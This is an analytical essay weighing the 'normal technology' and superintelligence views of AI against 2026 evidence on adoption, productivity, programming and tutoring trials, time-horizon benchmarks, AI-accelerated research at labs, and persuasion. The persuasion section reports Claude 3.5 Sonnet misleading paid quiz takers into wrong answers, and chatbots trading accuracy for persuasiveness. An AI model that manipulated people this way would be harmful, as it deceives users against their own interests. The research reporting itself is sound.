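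Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to cite the use of OpenAI's "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering. Almost a year after their release, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users were using them on any given day, which shows that people may not use a capability even after it is deployed. But the figure rose sharply when OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose the model automatically. Most users had never picked the better model from a menu, and OpenAI could fix that for all of them at once. Slow uptake can therefore result from product design, which a company can change much faster than a profession can change its habits.

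### Exposed jobs

To find out whether people are losing jobs to AI, economists usually compare occupations by their "exposure" to it, meaning how much of the work AI could in theory do. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) checked exposure scores against what workers reported. They showed nearly 14,000 workers the ten most important tasks in their occupations and asked which they did and which they used AI for. Exposure scores explained between 5% and 53% of the differences in AI use across occupations, depending on the score.

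Some predictions based on exposure scores were far off. The scores predicted that 61% of medical secretaries would use AI, but only 16.8% did, according to Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a summary by the same economists. They suggest that sensitive records hold back adoption in such jobs. If medical secretaries keep their jobs for now, privacy rules may be a bigger reason than the limits of AI.

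Some studies instead estimate exposure from records of chatbot conversations, but the software that sorts the conversations usually has no record of the user's occupation, so it puts a lawyer's brief and a scientist's report in the same category. Such software classified over 15% of ChatGPT conversations as editing written material, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which the government's database lists that task.

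Bick and colleagues call current use widespread but shallow. In more than four fifths of occupations, at least one worker in five uses AI, but there are very few tasks for which most workers use it, and none for which more than 70% do. People who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks, which suggests use will deepen as people gain experience. This finding supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that learning takes time, but it is also a reason to expect use to grow even if models stop improving.

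So far the effects on employment look small on average. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found no clear evidence in Europe or the United States that employment had changed more in industries that use more AI. Among the small businesses in the Goldman Sachs survey that used AI, 84% said it had not changed the size of their workforce, 6% said they had cut jobs because of it and 5% said they had added some. But averages can hide heavy losses in small occupations. Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay noted substantial job losses among copywriters and translators.

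### Productivity and the investment boom

If AI were transforming the economy, workers should be producing more per hour. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. This growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years, so there is no sign of a surge.

At current levels of AI use, a surge would be surprising. Workers' reported time savings have grown by about a third of a percentage point a year. Even if workers turned every hour saved into extra output, AI would account for only about a sixth of the 2.1%. Ordinary economic fluctuations could easily hide an effect of that size.

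*Mind the Gap* also found that productivity has recently grown faster in industries that use more AI, by similar amounts in Europe and the United States. The economists do not claim that AI caused the faster growth, and fast-growing industries may be quicker to try new tools.

The boom in building data centres is easier to see. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that it had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effects of the accompanying stock market boom. The gain is modest for such a large boom because most of the money goes on imports. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

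This spending, which proponents of fast change sometimes cite, is better evidence of what investors expect than of fast change itself, because a data centre adds to GDP while it is being built, whether or not anyone later finds a good use for it. Mint cites a JPMorgan Chase estimate that technology companies will need about $650 billion a year in AI revenue to make their planned investments worthwhile, compared with about $50 billion when the article appeared. Investors are betting, perhaps wrongly, that businesses will use AI far more than they do now.

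### Systems that few people use

All these figures describe AI systems people already had when surveyed. They are a reasonable basis for forecasting how those systems will spread over the next few years, but a much weaker one for predicting the effects of an AI that could do a whole job unaided. Low use in 2026 might mean that organisations are slow to change, in which case better AI would also spread slowly. Or it might mean that current AI is too unreliable for organisations to reorganise their work around it, in which case a reliable system could spread much faster.

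National surveys also capture almost nothing of what happens inside AI companies, where *AI 2027* expects the decisive changes to begin. Each wave of Bick and colleagues' survey reaches about 5,000 of some 200 million working-age adults. If 10,000 people work on AI at the leading American developers, on average only about one wave in four would include even one of them. AI could take over most of their research without changing any of the national figures.

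Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend using different evidence for different policies. Governments can adjust help for workers as job losses and productivity gains appear in the statistics, but should base safety and security measures on what AI systems can do. One development they think should prompt a rethink is AI automating more than half of AI research, which governments would have to learn about from the companies.

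## Trials and field studies of AI at work

Researchers measure how much people gain from using AI, which adoption figures can't show, by assigning it to some people at random or by following the same people before and after they start using it. Under the normal-technology view, gains should shrink between a single task and a finished product in use, so the most useful studies measure more than one stage.

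### Programming

Programmers adopted AI early, and few regulations slow them down. Researchers can also count what programmers produce at each stage of their work. A programmer writes lines of code, saves a set of related changes as a *commit*, and opens a *pull request* to ask colleagues to review changes and merge them into the project. A *release* is a numbered version, packaged for people to use.

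In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many current developers who appear not to use AI might be using it privately. Among developers who adopted every generation of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, lines of code rose about 17-fold and commits rose by 180%, but the number of projects they worked on rose by only 50% and releases by 30%.

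The gains shrank again when the software reached the public. Demirer and colleagues examined four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, and found that the number of new apps had risen in most of them since mid-2025. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months, judged by ratings or downloads, had not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, but the data don't show which.

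The study is weaker evidence than a randomised trial because developers chose when to adopt the tools, although an earlier experiment provides a check on its estimate for autocomplete. It also leaves out software that companies write for their own use. A release with five new features counts the same as a release with one, so some of the shrinkage may come from counting releases.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records for 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm over 28 months. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set engineers a target of merging twice as many pull requests within a year, and the firm put no limit on their use of AI tools. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. Announcing the target made little difference, but developers' output rose by about 12%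 when they started using AI and kept rising for months as they used it more.

The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers were not gaming the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the increase in output. How much of the doubling AI caused is less clear. The estimate that He and colleagues prefer compares developers with coworkers in the same month, and it puts the gain at 46% at the level of AI use in April 2026. Two other methods put the average gain after adoption at 14% and 18%, and neither result was statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think those methods understate an effect that grows over time.

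The share of pull requests that developers later reverted did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But humans reviewed only 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. AI reviewers' coverage rose from 19% to 84%. Flaws that nobody has noticed yet would not appear in the figures for reverted code, and the study does not measure what the extra code was worth to customers. He and colleagues consider the firm close to a best case. Even there, the gain was only about 12%, and may have been zero, in code repositories created before 2022.

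### Trials that developers no longer want to join

The best-known randomised trial of AI in programming is now mainly of historical interest. In early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to list 246 tasks from their own projects, and randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, though the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers. The ten who returned from the original trial were 18% faster with AI, and the new recruits were 4% faster. Both estimates are too uncertain to rule out no effect.

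METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because the people and tasks that would have gained most were missing. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. The refusals show that developers value AI, but participants in the first trial thought it was helping them when it was slowing them down.

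METR has since turned partly to surveys, and in early 2026 it asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed the speed and value of their work (METR 2026). The median respondent thought AI had made them three times as fast, but the median estimates of the increase in value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. One reason for the gap is that people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an elaborate dashboard for a small dataset. METR's own employees, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. These are self-reports from people who chose to answer, so the gap between speed and value is probably more informative than either number.

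### Whether AI will replace software engineers

Narayanan and Kapoor think the evidence from programming is already strong enough to reject the idea that AI will cause mass layoffs once it is capable enough. Their June 2026 article for AI as Normal Technology, *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, compares software engineering to a sandwich. The top layer is deciding what to build, the middle is writing it, and the bottom is delivering something the team has checked and can answer for. They argue that AI has shrunk the middle layer, but that better models alone will not remove the other two.

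They cite Demirer and colleagues' study as evidence, saying that agents produced eight times as much code but only 30% more releases. However, the 30% is for all the tools combined. The eightfold increase is for agents that work alongside a developer, and those raised releases by only 20%, which supports their argument slightly better.

Narayanan and Kapoor also examined layoffs that companies or the press had attributed to AI and found other explanations each time. Snap, for example, cited AI when it cut about 1,000 jobs, but an activist investor had been demanding lower costs. New York State asks companies that report mass layoffs whether AI was a cause. By late May 2026 only one had said yes, for 46 of about 25,000 workers.

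Layoffs are a poor test of AI's effect on employment, as the essay acknowledges, because companies can save money more easily by hiring fewer people. It cites research by Federal Reserve economists, who found that employment of software engineers was still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. Over three years, that would leave roughly 9% fewer engineering jobs. The research does not count people who became self-employed, so the real loss may be smaller. Narayanan and Kapoor expect cheaper software to increase demand for it, and therefore for engineers.

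A proponent of the superintelligence view could accept that people are the bottleneck today and still expect AI to take over the other layers. Two studies support that expectation. In the study by He and colleagues, the company moved much of its code review, which is part of delivery, to AI within a year. Demirer and colleagues found that autocomplete alone raised releases by 10%, compared with 30% for all generations of tools, so the gain at the end of the process has grown as the tools have improved.

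Narayanan and Kapoor write that limited capability is not what has protected the outer layers. But they expect people to keep checking important code partly because today's AI is too unreliable to trust, which is a limit on capability and may not last. Their better argument is that laws and professional norms can make a person accountable even if AI could do the job alone. The "won't" in the title is therefore partly a recommendation, which governments and companies could choose not to follow.

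### Tutoring

Researchers in education can test directly whether a tool achieved its purpose by measuring whether students learned more. Trials reported in 2026 found gains ranging from very small to substantial. The table gives them in standard deviations, which measure how widely students' scores vary. A gain of 0.26 would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

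| Trial | How students used AI | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, 1,763 pupils | In pairs, during lessons that their teachers planned around it | +0.26 after eight weeks |
| Tennessee, 18 middle schools | As an optional helper during online maths practice | +0.06 to +0.08 over a school year |
| 19 universities | In ways that their own instructors designed | +0.32, mostly in supervised written exams |

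Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes the trial in Sierra Leone, which randomly assigned half the maths classes in 12 schools to use Google's AI tutor. Teachers introduced each topic, set pupils to work with the tutor, and then led a class discussion. Most pupils used the tutor for at least the 12 hours Google had requested. An outside company wrote and ran the tests, which reduces the worry about Google evaluating its own product. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49, and pupils who were already good at maths gained most. The ordinary classes had no Gemini lessons on tablets or computers, so the trial can't separate the tutor's effect from the effects of the devices and the new style of lesson.

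The Tennessee pupils used the online learning site Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports that the gains were similar to those from Khan Academy without AI. Chalkbeat reported that most pupils ignored the chatbot, asked it about other things or tried to make it give them the answers. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, the site's founder, Sal Khan, emphasises a larger gain of 0.14 for pupils who took part actively all year. That figure is for the whole programme, so it does not show that the chatbot helped.

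Low use is common. LA School Report describes a Stanford study of another AI tutor that pupils were supposed to use for an hour a week. They averaged about two minutes in one school district and five in another.

AI can teach well when students sit through the tutoring. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor for the GRE, an American graduate school admissions test. AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains.

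*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.59. The instructors designed the AI for their own classes, which may help explain why the gain was much larger than in Tennessee. But university students differ in many ways from children in remedial maths sessions, so the comparison cannot prove that explanation.

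The trials support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that results depend on how people reorganise their work around a tool. They fit less well with the claim that reorganising takes decades. The teachers in Sierra Leone had at most six hours of training and were running the new lessons within weeks. Repeating that in every school in a country would be much harder, but mostly because of the work of organising and paying for it, since the teaching method is quick to learn.

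### Legal services

Even if AI makes lawyers much faster, their clients might not pay less. In *AI Won’t Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) stress the distinction between outputs, such as contracts and court filings, and outcomes, such as winning a case. In a lawsuit, each side needs better work than its opponent. If AI makes filings ten times cheaper, both sides may file more without either becoming more likely to win.

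Curl and colleagues use the precedent of discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which the parties must give each other relevant documents. Computers made documents easier to search but also created far more of them. Lawyers could pressure the other side to settle by demanding huge numbers of documents or handing over many irrelevant ones. Among Fortune 200 companies, average spending on large cases rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Curl and colleagues admit that this evidence cannot establish the effect of digitisation, and costs might have risen even more without it. The precedent shows that total costs may not fall when legal tasks get cheaper, but it does not show that AI will have the same result.

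The argument applies best to disputes between two well-funded opponents. It doesn't apply to work without an opponent, such as much estate planning, and it seems weaker for people who have no lawyer. More than 70% of Americans sued over debts lose because they never respond, even though many of the claims have no merit. A basic AI tool that explained the response form could change the outcome for them.

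Regulation may keep AI legal tools from people who need legal help. In most of the United States, only lawyers may apply the law to someone's particular situation. The nonprofit Upsolve, which trained volunteers to help New Yorkers answer debt lawsuits, won court protection from these rules but lost it on appeal. A company offering the same help through AI would face similar uncertainty.

States can loosen or tighten these rules. Arizona let people other than lawyers own law firms, and the number of businesses authorised under its new rules grew from 19 to 136 between 2022 and 2025. Utah ran a similar experiment but later tightened its requirements, and the number of authorised businesses then fell from 39 to 11.

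The number of judges is another limit. Curl and colleagues cite a rough prediction by the legal scholar Yonathan Arbel that AI will increase litigation two- to fivefold. People might find it cheaper to sue but wait longer for a decision, unless governments appoint more judges or let AI decide some cases.

### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

When AI speeds up only part of a job, the whole job speeds up by less. Suppose a job takes ten hours and AI makes half of it ten times faster. That half now takes 0.5 hours instead of five, and the other half still takes five. The whole job takes 5.5 hours, so it is about 1.8 times faster (10 ÷ 5.5). Even if AI did its half instantly, the job would be only twice as fast.

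Small law firms have an even tighter bottleneck. Curl and colleagues cite a 2017 survey in which lawyers spent only 2.3 hours of an eight-hour day on billable work. They spent much of the rest finding clients, doing administrative work and collecting payments. If AI made the billable work ten times faster and changed nothing else, a lawyer could handle only about 35% more cases, so help with the paperwork might be worth more than a model that excels at legal work.

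People who hold the superintelligence view say AI will automate the remaining half later, and the difference that would make can be calculated with the same arithmetic.

| Share of the job that AI makes ten times faster | Speed of the whole job |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times |
| 75% | 3.1 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times |
| 100% | 10 times |

Most of the gain in speed comes from automating the last parts of a job. Raising the automated share from half to three quarters adds 1.3 to the overall speedup, whereas automating the last tenth nearly doubles it. Modest gains in today's field studies are therefore compatible with very large gains later, and the studies can't show whether automating the last tenth will take two years or fifty.

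The calculation also assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. The METR researcher Thomas Kwa questions this in a personal analysis of Anthropic, which reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code as in 2021–2024. If coding had been half the job and every piece of code still needed the same amount of other work, code output could at most have doubled. Kwa (2026) concludes that other work limits output less than this, and that AI has probably made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. His estimate assumes that the new code is about as useful as the old, and he accepts that productivity may have less than doubled if AI writes much wordier code or people use it for things of little value. Demirer and colleagues' app-store results make that a serious possibility.

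Some of the remaining work will also stay with people even if AI can do it. The software company in He and colleagues' study could hand code review to AI whenever its managers chose, but a court cannot replace its judges without a change in the law. The remaining work is therefore likely to shrink soonest where a company can decide on its own to give it to AI, as AI companies can with much of their own research.

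## Tests of what AI systems can do

Field studies take months to run, so they usually describe AI systems that newer ones have already replaced. People who hold the superintelligence view rely more on tests of the latest models, especially METR's estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project calling METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

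### Time horizons

METR researchers proposed the time-horizon measure in March 2025. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve for each model to find the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This length is the model's time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, though the model may finish it in minutes.

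The best public models then had a horizon of about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the horizon at up to 27 hours in November 2026, more than three working days, and estimate that it doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it would grow tenfold in a year, to nearly seven working weeks. The rise from one hour to 27 over 20 months works out to a doubling every 4.2 months, so growth may have sped up. But METR used harder tasks for the new estimate, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

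The estimates for individual models are imprecise. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) discusses an error range of 5 to 66 hours. The best models now complete most of the tasks that METR used to rely on, and longer tasks are expensive to create. Timing two specialists on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work. Still, 66 hours is less than four doublings from 5 hours, so if the trend continues, even an error that large moves a forecast by only about a year.

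It matters more that a computer can check the answers to these tasks. Most work has no such check, and METR has started testing some of that work separately.

### What a 50% success rate is worth

A model that succeeds half the time can be very useful if people can easily check whether it has succeeded. A programmer with a good set of automatic tests can run the model four times and keep a version that passes. If the attempts are independent, at least one will succeed 94% of the time. A hospital pharmacist can't work this way, because they would learn that a dose was wrong only from its effect on the patient.

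In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) proposed a simple way to convert between success rates. Ord's model assumes an agent is equally likely to go wrong at every point in a task, so its chance of success halves each time the task grows by one time horizon. The table applies the model to a horizon of 27 hours.

| Success rate required | Longest task the model could do |
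|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2 minutes |

Real agents did somewhat worse in 2025 than Ord's model predicts. Bloom and colleagues found that requiring 80% success cut the horizon to about a fifth, compared with a third in the model.

Proponents of the superintelligence view have a good reply to the table, which looks like strong support for the normal-technology view. They can argue that demanding reliability delays the use of AI by a couple of years, not decades. Going from 23-minute tasks to 27-hour tasks takes just over six doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, models would be doing 27-hour tasks with 99% success in about 22 months.

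The reply works only if reliability improves in step with capability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), the paper behind the results in Narayanan's keynote, found that it had not. The paper drew on safety-critical engineering to define twelve measures, and tested 14 models on two benchmarks. Some of the measures cover how bad an agent's failures are, which a time horizon leaves out. Suppose two agents each fail to process one refund in a hundred, but one stops and asks for help while the other pays the wrong customer. They have the same success rate, but a company could safely use only the first.

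These models are older than the ones that reached 27 hours, so the gap may have narrowed. But the study shows why a longer time horizon is weak evidence that a hospital or bank could leave an agent unsupervised.

### Research tasks inside AI companies

The superintelligence view depends more on AI's use in AI research than on its use in hospitals, and AI companies have begun to publish their own measurements of that use. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents. The estimated share of tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated as the models improved, so the increase may not be due to better models alone.

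Results varied greatly by type of work. The table includes two more figures from the same OpenAI report, which the Russian site iXBT cited in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Task | Share that agents completed unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
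| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing the code that runs finished models | 25% |

The lowest figure is for coding, the skill at which models do best in tests. This is likely because benchmark tasks are self-contained, while a company's own code has thousands of connections and unwritten requirements. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about tacit knowledge, and it holds even inside an AI company.

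Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such data discredit forecasts based on METR's tests. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark imply that they should manage tasks 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. METR had expected a gap of up to tenfold, because specialists often work much faster than the people it timed.

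The gap looks smaller at a 50% success rate. At OpenAI, success fell by 11 percentage points from the shorter group of tasks to the longer one. Extending that slope gives a 50% horizon of roughly two hours, about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours, and an 80% horizon of about 20 minutes, close to Naam's figure. This rough calculation uses only two numbers, but it suggests that agents at OpenAI fail at many short tasks as well as long ones. Missing context and unclear instructions would explain that better than an inability to sustain long work.

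Naam's more damaging point is that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or the original *AI 2027* forecast implied. Four months is a short period, though, and OpenAI's success rate on the longer tasks nearly tripled between March and October. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic also reported that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026.

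### Research without an answer key

An agent that completes half of its assignments still needs someone to choose them, so Narayanan and Kapoor's team tested whether an agent could carry out a whole project. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central question from each of two unpublished papers under submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They then asked the researchers who wrote each paper to grade the result. Because the papers were unpublished, the agent could not have learned the answers in training.

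The authors rejected both of the agent's papers. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology explains that this work is harder than a benchmark because researchers often can't tell right away whether they have succeeded, and have to drop approaches that aren't working and try unconventional ones.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders had also spent months on their own answers, which may have made them harder to please. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic has since produced a better model. Narayanan and Kapoor gave their August account of the study a suitably cautious title, "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research".

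Chan and colleagues cite more favourable evidence, including an automated system that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a major conference. Kirgis and colleagues don't trust that kind of test, because overworked reviewers make somewhat random decisions. Chan and colleagues also cite research in which AI was sometimes better than experts at predicting which ideas would work. This research is harder to dismiss, because choosing ideas is the skill that agents supposedly lack.

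Agents at OpenAI show similarly mixed results. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, they have cut the time needed to test experimental tools from several days to one. But they still struggle to plan experiments and judge research, and work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. Checking the work therefore uses up some of the time the agents save.

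METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new tests of AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. But the best models had improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

Most of these findings are compatible. METR's time horizon is based on well-defined tasks, OpenAI's figures on pieces of real projects, and the case studies on whole projects. AI could do well at the first, moderately well at the second and badly at the third, because a project also requires someone to decide which tasks are worth doing.

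The main disagreement is over how long people will remain better than AI at deciding which ideas to pursue. OpenAI's post-training and safety researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind the company's latest models. Some of its pre-training researchers said they had developed ideas with Codex, the company's agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ones. Another thought people still had better judgement about which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

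### How much faster AI progress has become

AI could speed up research by testing ideas faster, even if people still choose the ideas. The strongest evidence that it has is METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled. The main figure behind that estimate is reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, its models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8.

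OpenAI's figures show a much smaller acceleration. Its index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than the 14 points a year that the research group Epoch AI estimates for the whole field since late 2024. However, OpenAI and Anthropic chose different baselines. OpenAI's comparison starts after models that reason step by step had begun to appear, so it may leave out an earlier acceleration. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals.

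It is also unclear how much of Anthropic's acceleration is due to AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR also considered hiring, new data and a research breakthrough, and thought these could have started the acceleration but not sustained it. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think higher spending and other inputs account for much of the acceleration.

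Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had a legitimate reason, which was to avoid helping its competitors, but without that evidence readers have to take METR's most important conclusion partly on trust.

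Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. They probably overestimated their gains, as participants in METR's 2025 programming trial did. If their estimate was right, a twelvefold gain in productivity led to only a twofold gain in progress.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), METR employee Ajeya Cotra extrapolates from the report, which she did not work on. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive calculation implies superintelligence within a year. The calculation is naive because it depends on the strength of the feedback loop, which nobody has measured well. OpenAI's smaller figure is a reason to doubt that the whole industry is on that path, but it does not rule out that Anthropic is.

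### Mathematics

Epoch AI looked for acceleration in several measures of AI progress and found it mainly in programming and mathematics. The clearest rapid jump since then has been in mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult problems that Epoch introduced in November 2024, when the best models solved fewer than 2% of them. Epoch later added an even harder group, Tier 4, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's 2026 model scored 98% on it.

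AI has also solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* (2026) reports that by September 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations for flowing fluids. In November a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof, produced with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls the hypothesis perhaps the most important unsolved problem in mathematics.

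Both views would expect AI to advance especially fast at mathematical proofs. A program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, so a model can attempt millions of problems and learn from the results without a person grading them. This doesn't require recruiting patients or waiting for a factory to build anything. Failed attempts also do little harm. A system that finds one correct proof in a thousand tries is still useful if a checker can identify it. A self-driving car that failed that often would be unusable.

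The same conditions let AlphaZero master chess in hours, so the mathematical results don't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's account of why self-driving cars took so long. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis also wouldn't change much outside mathematics by itself. Number theorists have already worked out many of the hypothesis's consequences by assuming it is true.

But the results should make people less confident about which intellectual work is too hard for AI. AI has now proved a famous conjecture, yet in a small study by Kirgis and colleagues it failed to write a publishable machine learning paper. Two years ago, the proof would have seemed the better test of deep originality. How difficult people find a task is evidently a poor guide to when AI will be able to do it.

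AI research resembles both mathematics and medicine in some ways. Much of it consists of trying to improve a score, and an agent can check for itself whether the score has improved, but there is no automatic way to check whether a research question was worth asking. If most useful AI research turns out to be improving scores, the recent history of mathematics is a good guide to what will happen next.

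### Forecasting and persuasion

In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at two tasks for which no proof checker exists: forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, and persuading people to act against their own interests.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, tests part of the first prediction. Forecasters give probabilities for events that haven't happened yet, so a model can't have seen the answers. The score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025 a group of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, scored 0.081, and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. Models had been improving by about 0.016 a year, and the institute projected that they would match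 the superforecasters in late 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028.

AI had also begun to beat most individual forecasters. A system built by the British company Mantic came eighth in the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest with more than 500 entrants.

The prediction was holding in late 2025, but those results are too old to show whether it still holds. AI merely catching up with trained teams would not refute it, because Narayanan and Kapoor said only that AI would not do *meaningfully* better than them. A lead on ForecastBench might not extend to geopolitics, because many of its questions are about economic and other data. The prediction would fail if AI clearly and repeatedly beat teams of good forecasters on political questions.

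Elections and wars depend partly on chance, which limits how well anyone can predict them. If good forecasters are already near that limit, as Narayanan and Kapoor think, even a far more capable AI would do only slightly better. Their prediction that AI will not greatly outperform these forecasters could therefore come true even if AI overtook people at most other work, so it would not be much evidence against superintelligence.

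The prediction about persuasion looks less likely to hold. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in an online quiz. During the quiz, either another person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to persuade them to choose a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. The human persuaders earned a bonus for succeeding, but Claude was more persuasive, whether it was steering people towards the right answer or a wrong one. The people it misled earned less money, so it persuaded them to act against their own interests.

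Narayanan and Kapoor could still object that the stakes were small and that the human persuaders weren't trained. The quiz takers also didn't know they were giving anything up. Misleading someone about a trivia question is much easier than persuading them to hand over their savings. The essay had already criticised earlier persuasion tests because participants had little or nothing to lose.

That criticism applies more strongly to most research on political persuasion, because changing an opinion in a survey has no consequences for the participant. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with chatbots. The chatbots changed opinions most when they filled their arguments with information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

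The quiz is therefore evidence against the prediction but does not refute it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also far weaker than current models. A fair test would compare AI with professional salespeople or con artists and have participants risk money that mattered to them. Ethics boards are unlikely to approve that experiment, so better evidence may have to come from real frauds.

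## Incidents and misuse, where harm need not wait for adoption

Slow diffusion does not protect against criminals, who can misuse a new model the day it comes out. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in their reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their argument about misuse depends instead on the offence-defence balance and on how well society prepares.

Criminal groups also need some time to adapt to AI, though no regulator or professional body makes them wait. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, describes an underground economy of people who sell access to hacked networks, move money and trade in hacking tools. No single task holds most of this economy back, but Saxe thinks that agents able to help with many tasks could transform it.

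### Dangers that developers did not plan

Thompson argues that every general-purpose technology brings risks that are hard to predict from earlier ones. He thinks AI is worse in this respect because even its developers don't know in advance which dangerous abilities will emerge. A missile's designers decide what it should do, whereas a company that trains a language model must test it to find out what it can do. Thompson fears that AI will quickly become dangerous in one field after another. He concludes that governments must be able to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous, which Narayanan and Kapoor call extraordinary intervention.

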